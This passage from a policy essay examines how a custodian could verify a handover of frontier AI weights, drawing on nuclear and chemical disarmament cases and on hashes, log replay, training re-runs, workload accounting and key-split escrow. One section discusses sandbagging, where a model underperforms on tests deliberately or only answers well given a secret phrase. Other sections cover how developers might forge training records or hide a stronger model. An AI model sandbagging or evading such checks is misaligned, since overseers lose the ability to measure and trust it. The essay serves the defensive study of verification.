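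A seizure would also give other countries much less warning. A country that seized the AI custodian's data centre, with the weights loaded and the keys available, could be using the model the same day, whereas a country that seized a plutonium plant under the consultants' scheme would have needed a year or more to build a useful arsenal. The custodian could spread its data centres among nations to preserve the balance, but every site that ran the model would hold another copy to guard.

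The order of the stages is also a problem. Starting with raw materials would mean starting with a census of chips, which a rival might refuse for the reason the Soviets gave, that it would reveal where everything is. The leading state would want to give up its weights last. In 1946 the equivalent step, giving up the bombs, would have been comparatively easy to check. Goldschmidt puts the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, too few for the government to have hidden a significant number. Weights are harder to check because a state could keep a model by hiding a single copy.

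The consultants' point about knowledge probably applies more strongly to AI than to uranium. A custodian that only stored the models it received would soon lose track of how much compute a dangerous model requires, and therefore what size of cluster to look for. To keep up, it would have to train frontier models itself, and governments would then want to monitor it. The consultants foresaw this for their Authority and suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it.

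### Finding something and proving what it is

In the earlier formula for suspicion, *d* was the chance that a search exposes something hidden. It equals *f* × *v*, where *f* is the chance that inspectors find the hidden thing and *v* is the chance that, once they find it, they can show it to be a violation. Ownership mainly affects *v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 60% chance of finding an undeclared data centre. Under a treaty that only restricts what data centres may compute, they might prove misuse in a quarter of the cases where they find one, which makes *d* 15%. If possession is itself the violation, *v* is close to 1 and *d* is close to 60%. If a verifier starts with a 20% suspicion and its inspectors prove no violation, that suspicion falls to about 17.5% under the first treaty and about 9% under the second. Ownership may also raise *f* a little, because inspectors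 have fewer lawful sites to sort through.

For a drive in a safe, *f* might be 1%. Even if possessing the drive is enough to prove a violation, *d* is at most 1%, so the verifier's suspicion falls only from 20% to 19.8%.

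## How completeness was checked when states gave up weapons

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, and reactors and enrichment plants kept running while diplomats argued about it. Each year of production made a complete handover harder to check, because inspectors would have to account for all the bomb material a country had ever made.

By the mid-1950s the nuclear powers accepted that nobody could verify that a country had given up all its bomb material. In May 1955 the Soviet government told the UN's disarmament subcommittee that a country could evade any controls and make nuclear weapons in secret. Later that year the United States put its earlier disarmament proposals on hold, partly because its scientists knew no way to find bomb material that a country had already made and hidden.

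When a country has made a lot of plutonium, a small percentage error in the estimated total can hide enough for many bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. If a country had made 100 tonnes and inspectors estimated the total to within 1%, they could still be wrong by a tonne, enough for 125 bombs. For a country that had made 50 kilograms, the same percentage error would be half a kilogram.

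Arms controllers responded by limiting things they could count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how American and Soviet treaties capped the weapons that were ready to launch. Each side could watch these weapons by satellite and, under later treaties, inspect them at the other's bases. Neither had to prove how much plutonium it had made. Test bans were also practical, since sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries renounced nuclear weapons before they had made any, so inspectors could start with a small stock of material and track it.

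Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of each system, although at most a few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation. Earlier inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

When a country that has already made bomb material or nerve gas says it has given everything up, none of this is enough to establish whether the claim is true. Inspectors have had to check such claims several times since 1991.

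### Working out what a country must have made

Besides searching for hidden material, inspectors can work out how much a country must have produced and ask where it all went, a method specialists call nuclear archaeology.

Inspectors start with operating records, such as how much uranium went into a plant, how many hours the plant ran and how much electricity it used. They then compare the records with physical evidence. Some reactors contain graphite blocks to slow down neutrons, and the neutrons gradually change the impurities in the graphite. A graphite sample therefore gives an estimate of all the plutonium the reactor has ever made. The plutonium itself also provides evidence. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier isotopes its plutonium contains. After the plutonium is separated from the fuel, one isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can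 estimate when the separation took place.

The comparison itself is simple arithmetic:

gap = estimated production − declared stock − known uses and losses.

A gap may mean the country has hidden something, but it may also come from poor measurements or sloppy bookkeeping. Inspectors therefore need to know whether the gap is larger than the margin of error.

One badly measured quantity can make the whole balance unreliable. Suppose an enrichment plant has taken in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which about 0.7% (700 kilograms) is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Some of the uranium-235 goes into a small amount of enriched product, and the rest stays in about 99 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the operator's measurement of the share of uranium-235 in the depleted uranium is off by 0.03 percentage points, the balance is off by about 30 kilograms. That is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA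 counts as enough for a bomb. The plant's figures are invented, but inspectors had much the same problem in South Africa.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, took them apart in secret, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear plants and material, with no mention of a weapons programme.

The IAEA's member states asked it to check that South Africa's list was complete. According to the agency's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, and the inspectors asked for more. They obtained the accounts of both enrichment plants, records of imported uranium, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

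The inspectors calculated a uranium-235 balance for each plant and found a discrepancy in both. One possible reason was that the pilot plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium properly but not the depleted uranium, because it was worth so little. The plant's other records were consistent with one another and with its declared output. The agency gave no figure for either discrepancy, and in September 1992 it concluded that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

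Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. A week before the speech he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before he spoke.

The inspectors had already visited one of the programme's sites, the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari desert, in 1992. They saw a building with a large concrete ramp on the floor and found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa hadn't tested a bomb there, but in the 1970s it had dug two shafts for testing, which the agency's 1992 account does not mention.

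The list of bomb material, however, was probably complete. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium to and from the weapons programme. They concluded that the programme had returned all of it before inspections began. By then they had made 22 trips to the country and examined many thousands of records from the pilot plant, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its design. The gap in the pilot plant's balance shrank so much that they thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were right.

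The inspectors could not check everything. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because officials considered it ordinary metal. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device either. For the later devices, the inspectors compared handwritten lists with logbooks and with the identification numbers on surviving parts. The material balance for the second enrichment plant was still unresolved, although that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

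The IAEA's broadest assurance is that it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in a country. South Africa first received it in the agency's statement for 2010, 19 years after the original list, according to Olli Heinonen's chapter in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Some of the delay was South Africa's own, because it didn't adopt the wider inspection agreement that the assurance requires until 2002.

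### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the same laboratory, and by July they had found a discrepancy. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other, and that neither fitted the declared history of the fuel. The analyses indicated several operations, according to a history of the agency on a United Nations website.

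The agency wanted to take samples at two more sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building, but later information indicated that it had another level below ground. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party.

In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access. In the first-hand account *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the former inspector Kelley (2023) counts this as one of only two exceptions in about 50 years to the agency's reluctance to use its power to call special inspections. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations. The inspectors still could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or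 kilograms.

A rough balance shows what they were up against. The reactor at Yongbyon produced 25 megawatts of heat, and a reactor of its type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. A year at full power would therefore make

25 × 365 × 0.9 g ≈ 8.2 kg.

Albright estimated, from intelligence and the inspectors' findings, that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. That corresponds to somewhere between nine and nineteen months at full power. Taking the middle of his range and subtracting the declared stock gives

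(9.5 ± 3.5) − 0.1 = 9.4 ± 3.5 kg.

The gap is well outside the margin of error, and at the top of the range it exceeds one bomb's worth. But the margin is only as reliable as the assumptions about how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor, and when. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* treats 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium from this reactor as the worst case. Some American intelligence agencies added 1 to 2 kilograms from a small research reactor, while other agencies and the IAEA thought that reactor had contributed a few hundred grams at most.

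Inspectors took about two months to show that North Korea's declaration was wrong, and the fuel still in the main reactor might have shown by how much. But in May 1994, as North Korea was unloading that fuel, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, warned that his inspectors had not been able to sample it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). Without access, they never established the size of the error.

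### Iraq

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared plants. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq omitted its main uranium enrichment programme from its first declarations, then admitted to it in July 1991, after inspectors had seen some of the equipment.

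Kelley describes the inspections as a quasi-military operation with a highly uncooperative host. The IAEA was used to checking inventories of nuclear material, so it had to bring in outside experts on weapons and centrifuges.

Iraq also made its own position worse. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, with no inspectors present and few usable records. When it later said that the weapons no longer existed, it was largely telling the truth but had little to prove it with. (Defectors and interviews filled some of the gaps.)

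Facing another invasion, Iraq began to cooperate extensively in 2003. By then the IAEA had a large and experienced team. According to Kelley, the team thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind and that the old one had ended in the early 1990s. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. One lesson Kelley draws is that other governments may not accept a successful disarmament.

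Iraq's account of its nuclear programme went from badly false to essentially true over twelve years, although inspectors were out of the country for almost four of them. But its early lies had given others a reason to doubt its later statements.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has verified that all of them were destroyed. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria declared and shipped out in 2014.

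The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its inspectors have raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. The rest involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit sites and interview the programme's former experts. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels.

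In May 2026 a team found dozens of bombs and rockets that Syria had not declared. Hammoud (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, that some of the bombs were the type used in two attacks in 2017 and that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

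The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, also from the state agency). In early November, OPCW inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

Fernando Arias, who headed the OPCW at the time, said the May discovery confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. But Russia's delegate at the Security Council questioned how quickly the inspectors were assigning blame, UN News' *Syria* reported.

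Checking is slow even when the government cooperates. Syria's new officials have to declare a programme they did not run, and they are still finding its records. They have handed over more than 60,000 pages, according to Syria's UN representative. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. The OPCW (2026) has started a fresh inventory of the whole programme. In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the convention, the OPCW still did not consider the country's declaration accurate and complete.

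### Why South Africa was easier to believe

An unexplained gap in a state's account of its weapons shows that the account is unreliable, but not whether the missing items still exist. For years, the governments of Iraq and Syria both gave accounts with such gaps and obstructed inspectors. Iraq had little left to hide by 2003, whereas Assad's government was hiding bombs.

| Country | Records | Access | Time taken |
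|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Production records mostly survived; officials destroyed the weapons documents | Every site inspectors asked to see | About 2 years for the highly enriched uranium, 19 for the broadest assurance |
| North Korea | Too few to explain the samples | Refused at two important sites | 2 months to find the contradiction; amount never settled |
| Iraq | Incomplete, partly because of secret destruction | Obstructed at first, extensive in 2003 | 12 years |
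| Syria | Withheld under Assad, now arriving in bulk | Much wider since December 2024 | More than 12 years, unfinished |

I think the production records were the most useful check on completeness in South Africa's case. Plant staff had written them for their own purposes over about fifteen years, and a forger would have had to make the electricity figures, uranium flows and plant logs all agree. The programme's small size also helped, because it limited the possible error.

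Cooperation beyond what the law required mattered mainly because it gave the inspectors those records. It did not prove that a state was being honest. In 1992 the IAEA noted South Africa's cooperation approvingly while the government was still hiding that it had ever built a bomb.

South Africa also had less reason to keep any weapons back. Kelley points out that it was going through radical political change and had decided that giving them up was in its own interest. Other countries trusted it enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under inspection. They did not extend that trust to Libya, which gave up a failing weapons programme in 2003 after watching the invasion of Iraq. The United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, from Libya.

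A change of motive is hard to observe, though. The clearest sign is a change of government, as in Syria, and a verifier can't count on that.

Kelley's first lesson from these inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been analysed thoroughly. This can be hard to follow because the evidence may itself be dangerous. In South Africa, IAEA inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and parts, and the archive records three months later, so that nobody could use them to build a bomb. A custodian of AI would face the same choice over a developer's research files, which would help the custodian check the declaration but would also help a thief train a model.

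### What has a counterpart in AI

Verifiers could apply much of this method to chips. Factories record how many they make and sellers record where they send them, so a verifier can compare the total with the chips it finds, much as inspectors compared the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it. Electricity bills would provide a separate check. Chips are harder to trace in one respect. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. He still thinks states could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI chips to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. States would first need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system they could expand quickly.

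A verifier could also compare what a developer's chips could have computed with the training runs it has declared, as the IAEA did with the capacity of South Africa's pilot plant. But the past-production problem would recur. If the chips could have carried out 10²⁷ operations over their lifetime, accounting for these to within 10% could leave 10²⁶ operations unexplained. That is ten times the training compute above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Chips also spend much of their time serving users, which makes it harder to account for all their operations.

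Frontier AI has only a partial counterpart to the physical traces that weapons programs leave. Unlike a graphite block from a reactor, a used chip keeps no lasting record of its past work. The logs and saved checkpoints of a training run should agree with each other and with the declared compute, just as North Korea's plutonium should have matched its waste, but inspectors can check this only if the developer has kept them. South Africa's older records survived by luck, so governments negotiating a handover should require developers to preserve their electricity, computing and access logs before the talks get far.

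There is no equivalent of a material balance for file copies. A kilogram of plutonium in a secret store is missing from the accounts, but copying a file leaves the original intact, so the accounts would balance however many copies the developer had kept. Access logs might show that someone made a copy, unless that person could switch off or edit the logs. Arms controllers could not account for every kilogram of plutonium either, and they limited missiles instead. For AI, the matching step would be to control the chips that a hidden copy needs to run.

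## Checking that the model handed over is the real one

A delivery is authentic if the weights are those of the owner's best system. A dishonest owner could instead hand over a checkpoint from months before the end of training, or a compressed copy that makes more mistakes. It could train the real model a little further so that the model does badly at certain tasks. It could also deliver the same model its customers have been using and conceal a stronger one that only its own researchers use.

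The custodian can check whether it was given an old, compressed or damaged model by examining the file it received and the records of how the owner made and used the model. That file contains no evidence of a stronger model the owner hasn't disclosed, so to find one, the custodian has to work out what the owner's chips were doing.

### Fingerprints lodged before the deal

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a model's hash to an outsider without revealing the model. On delivery, the custodian computes the hash again, and if it matches, the file is the one the developer originally hashed.

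*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but not the process that produced it. A developer that expects to lose control could submit the hash of a weak model and claim it was the flagship's. A hash recorded on the day of the model's release, before anyone had mentioned a handover, is much better evidence than one recorded the week before signing.

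Hashes of the whole series of checkpoints are better still, because they let the custodian ask for the last checkpoint and notice if it receives an earlier one. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint, and to the training data used between checkpoints, with at least one independent body, in the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

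### Re-running old requests

The verifier can use the developer's logs to check whether the committed file is the model that customers used. Suppose the developer records every request and answer, and lodges hashes of the log as it goes. At the handover, the verifier picks random entries, checks them against the hashes, and runs the same requests through the delivered weights. If the model is the one that served customers, its answers should match those in the log.

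The same model can give different answers to the same request, even with the deliberate randomness switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request on a large open model produced 80 different answers.

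Rounding can change a model's output, so a test that demanded identical text would often fail an honest developer and give a dishonest one an excuse for any mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues instead have the verifier feed the request and the whole logged answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. Using the same random seed, the verifier works out which token (a word or part of a word) the model would have chosen at each position. If the log has a different token, the verifier measures how far its score falls below that of the model's choice. Rounding mostly produces small gaps, while a different model produces more and larger ones.

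More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model honestly. With 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text), the method could tell a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the main version of the test missed the smallest changes in one of the three models. The largest model had 30 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

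Karvonen and colleagues assume that the verifier has a trusted copy of the model and uses it to check answers. In a handover, the custodian could use the same comparison to check the copy against old answers, but only if the log is genuine. A developer could run the weak model on old requests and write a new log to match. Hashes of the original log, lodged when the answers were produced, would expose this. Customers who kept their own answers might also expose it, although they would rarely have the random seed. A simpler score that doesn't use the seed needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as compression.

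Exact matching may also be possible. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Using these records, a program on ordinary processors reproduced a small model's intermediate results bit for bit, for four types of Nvidia chip. The method fails when parts of a chip add to the same total in an unpredictable order, as happened with some compressed models. The program also doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, though Cankaya expects it could.

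Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because operators use such varied hardware and software. A custodian that takes over the developer's machines has an advantage because it can re-run the requests on the original equipment.

Random checks can also expose a developer that gave a few favoured users a better model and logged their answers under the ordinary model's name. If a share *f* of the log entries is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is

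1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

For *f* = 1%, 300 checks give a 95% chance, and for *f* = 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the log. But the sample cannot include requests that the developer never logged.

A rival state would have to run these checks without seeing the weights, because the owner won't share them. A zero-knowledge proof would let the owner show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. Cankaya's system overview describes one system that takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Ten such chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.28% of the day's requests were false. Proofs for frontier models would take more computation.

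### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests need the fewest records. The custodian tests the model on problems in mathematics, programming or biology and compares the results with the developer's earlier scores. An old checkpoint handed over in place of the current model would probably score lower.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes it difficult to check a model by testing it. A developer could train a model to give poor answers in one subject, or to give good ones only when the request contains a secret phrase. (A secret phrase could also trigger harmful behaviour, which is a separate danger.) The model might also underperform without the developer intending it, if it has learned to avoid high scores. So although a high score on fresh problems shows that the model can solve them, a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that it is underperforming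 deliberately.

The custodian can investigate a low score in ways an outside examiner can't, because it has the weights. It can train the model briefly on a few worked examples. If the model's scores rise by more than that training could explain, it probably had the ability already. The custodian can also compare the results with the logs, since a model that solved hard chemistry problems for customers in March should still be able to solve them in June.

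*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing checkpoints with scaling laws, the observed trends that link a model's performance to its training compute. If a model took ten times as much compute to train as its predecessor but performs no better, the developer would need to explain why. These trends are imprecise, so the comparison would expose only a large shortfall in performance.

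The tests themselves may not be good enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluation was still in its early stages. They thought many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the examiner had the right model and a secure place to test it.

### Re-running parts of the training

Training records can show whether the delivered weights are the final weights from the declared training run. The verifier can't check this by repeating the whole run, because that would take as much compute as the original, and two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights.

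Short stretches of training can be repeated with only small rounding differences. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the data used between them. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to rules on large training runs. The verifier would re-run selected segments of a training transcript, which also lists the run's settings and the order of its data.

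Other researchers then found ways to forge such transcripts with less computation than honest training requires. A forger can choose the starting weights or arrange the data so that a fake run seems to lead to the desired model, or splice together segments of different runs. Baker and colleagues note that splicing leaves discrepancies only where the segments meet, which random sampling would probably miss, so they recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment.

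Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, widened the goal to proof-of-training-data, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. To guard against forgery, they proposed that the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger cannot choose them. The verifier also tests each checkpoint for signs of temporary memorisation, because a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

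Baker and colleagues still call the defences heuristic, since someone may invent an attack that gets past them. For example, a forger might submit training code that ignores the data and copies in weights prepared earlier. Frontier developers also commonly use reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, and a data order fixed in advance doesn't suit that method.

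More recent work has made the checks more practical but hasn't settled whether they work on large models. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer submits a single hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and only then learns which segments the verifier will re-run. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, *k* checks catch at least one with probability at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Thirty checks would therefore catch a run that is one-tenth fabricated about 96% of the time.

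Nguyen and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares the submitted training run with one the verifier carries out. The test caught strong tampering but could not recognise fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics. Most of the system's accuracy came from re-running segments, while most of its computation went into the verifier's own training run. A custodian could therefore skip the statistical test and avoid most of the computation, while keeping most of the accuracy. The full system took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once. A model with a trillion weights would be at least two million times larger than the ones they tested, which had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights.

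*OVIG* (2026) checks training through its gradients, the signals that determine how each step changes the weights. It is not designed to catch every departure from the declared training run.

### Looking for a stronger model in the accounts

A developer could pass all these tests with its second-best model. To rule this out, the verifier needs workload accounting, which compares chip capacity with declared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this as a way to prove that no secret training run took place. If the declared workloads are accurate and use all of the data centres' capacity, none is left for undeclared training.

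Take an invented developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Over a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) they could perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations.

If the declared runs total 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations, then 2.6 × 10²⁶ are unexplained. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by a rough outside estimate, so the unexplained operations would be enough for 13 runs of that size.

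But the 40% is only an assumption, and the gap depends heavily on it.

| Assumed utilisation | Possible operations in a year | Unexplained | GPT-4-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.01 × 10²⁷ | 0.01 × 10²⁷ | Less than one |
| 35% | 1.10 × 10²⁷ | 0.10 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 0.26 × 10²⁷ | 13 |
| 50% | 1.58 × 10²⁷ | 0.58 × 10²⁷ | 29 |

Lowering the assumed utilisation from 40% to 35% removes about 60% of the gap. A developer with a secret model would therefore claim that its chips had run inefficiently, which would often be hard to disprove. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements.

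The developer could also inflate the declared total, for example by listing the same job twice or submitting programs containing calculations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues propose searching for near-duplicates, inspecting the code and asking for intermediate results, and they think the unperformed calculations would be the hardest to catch. The developer might also declare secret training as ordinary customer traffic. Devices that measure chip activity could help detect this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power readings.

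Even a small gap may matter, because the developer could make a stronger model by further training a copy of the one it plans to deliver, using a fraction of the original compute. Workload accounting is better at ruling out a large secret training run than a modest improvement to a declared model, and it covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

### Records that must already exist

Most of these checks depend on records from before the transfer, and a developer cannot create trustworthy ones afterwards.

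| Check | Records needed before the transfer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Hashes of all checkpoints, lodged with an outsider during training | Routine for ordinary files |
| Re-running requests | Committed logs with random seeds, settings, software versions, chip types and batch sizes | Demonstrated on open models: statistical matching up to 30 billion weights, full bit-exact emulation on 4 billion |
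| Testing capabilities | Earlier scores and samples of real use | Testing is routine; ruling out deliberate underperformance is unsolved |
| Re-running training | Checkpoints, data and its order, random seed and code, with hashes lodged during training | Demonstrated on small models |
| Workload accounting | Chip counts, a full list of workloads, and power or utilisation records | Proposed as a whole; power-based detection of training tested in simulation |

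Training records take up a lot of storage because each checkpoint of a large model is a very big file. Under the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the developer can delete most checkpoints once the verifier has drawn its sample. This requires the verifier to draw samples during training, perhaps years before a handover.

Good records for one check don't make up for missing records for another. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. A developer with perfect hashes but no record of how busy its chips were could deliver an authentic copy of its second-best model.

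If a developer has kept none of these records, the custodian has only capability tests and any answers customers saved. It can start collecting the missing records when the agreement is signed, but they will help verify only models trained after that.

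## Copies of the weights: escrow, erasure and what cannot be proved

A custodian can confirm that it has the right file by matching the hashes and re-running the old requests. It can't confirm that this is the only copy, because although the old owner can prove that it has a set of weights, no protocol can prove that it doesn't have another.

Weights are also quick to copy and cheap to store. A trillion-weight model that takes up one terabyte can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model on ordinary cloud servers costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backups. The post is about preserving retired models openly, but a secret copy need not cost more.

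### Proving possession and proving absence

*Proof of retention* proposes that AI companies should regularly prove they still have their retired models. A company would register a model's hash when it archived the file, and later publish short proofs that anyone could check without seeing the file. In a typical scheme, each proof depends on randomly chosen parts of the file, so a company that had deleted it couldn't produce one. A company could still register and keep a file full of zeros, so an auditor would have to confirm that the hash belongs to a real model.

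According to the same post, Anthropic promised in November 2025 that, for as long as the company exists, it will not delete the weights of any model it has released. A complete transfer would force Anthropic to break that promise or pass it on to the custodian.

No protocol can prove that a company has kept no copy of its weights. Suppose an honest company deletes its weights and follows the protocol. A dishonest company can copy its weights to a hidden drive beforehand and then do exactly what the honest company did. The verifier receives the same messages from both, so any protocol that passes the honest company also passes the dishonest one. In the earlier formula for suspicion, *d* is zero, so a verifier whose suspicion started at 20% is still at 20%.

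Cryptographers have reached the same conclusion about encrypted files. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) points out that nobody can prove deletion with classical information alone, because the recipient can copy the file first. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) adds that a deletion certificate for such a file shows at most that the holder deleted one copy.

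Quantum information is different because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it. Broadbent and Islam designed a scheme in which the recipient proves deletion by making a measurement that leaves the encrypted message unreadable, even with the key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a version for users who have only ordinary computers, although the server that stores the data must still be a quantum computer.

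The scheme does not help against a former owner, because it works on a recipient who has held the encrypted message but not yet the key, and a developer has had the unencrypted weights since training them. It might one day help to check on the custodians of an escrow, who, like that recipient, hold encrypted data without the key.

### How escrow works

Weight escrow means placing the weights with a third party, or splitting them or their keys among several parties so that none can use them alone. A version with five custodians could work like this:

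1. The custodians confirm that the file is the agreed model, using the hashes and tests described earlier.
2. A machine under their joint control generates a random key and encrypts the file with it.
3. The machine splits the key into five shares, gives one to each custodian, and erases the original key.
4. The custodians store the encrypted file at two or more guarded sites, in case of fire or seizure.
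5. If an event named in the agreement occurs, the custodians vote on release. Three of them can then restore the key, at a place the agreement specifies.

The third step relies on a fact about curves. Two points fix a straight line, but it takes three to fix a parabola. Let the key be 7, and hide it in a parabola with two other randomly chosen numbers, say 3 and 2:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five shares are the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three custodians can recover the key by calculating

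3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two custodians can't, because many parabolas pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

With a threshold of three, the escrow survives the loss of two shares, and two corrupt custodians can't open it. A threshold of four would also stop three corrupt custodians, but losing two shares would then make the escrowed copy permanently unrecoverable.

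Escrow controls later use of the escrowed copy, but not of any copies made before the second step, when the file was still readable. The old owner could deliver the true model for the custodians to encrypt and still keep a duplicate.

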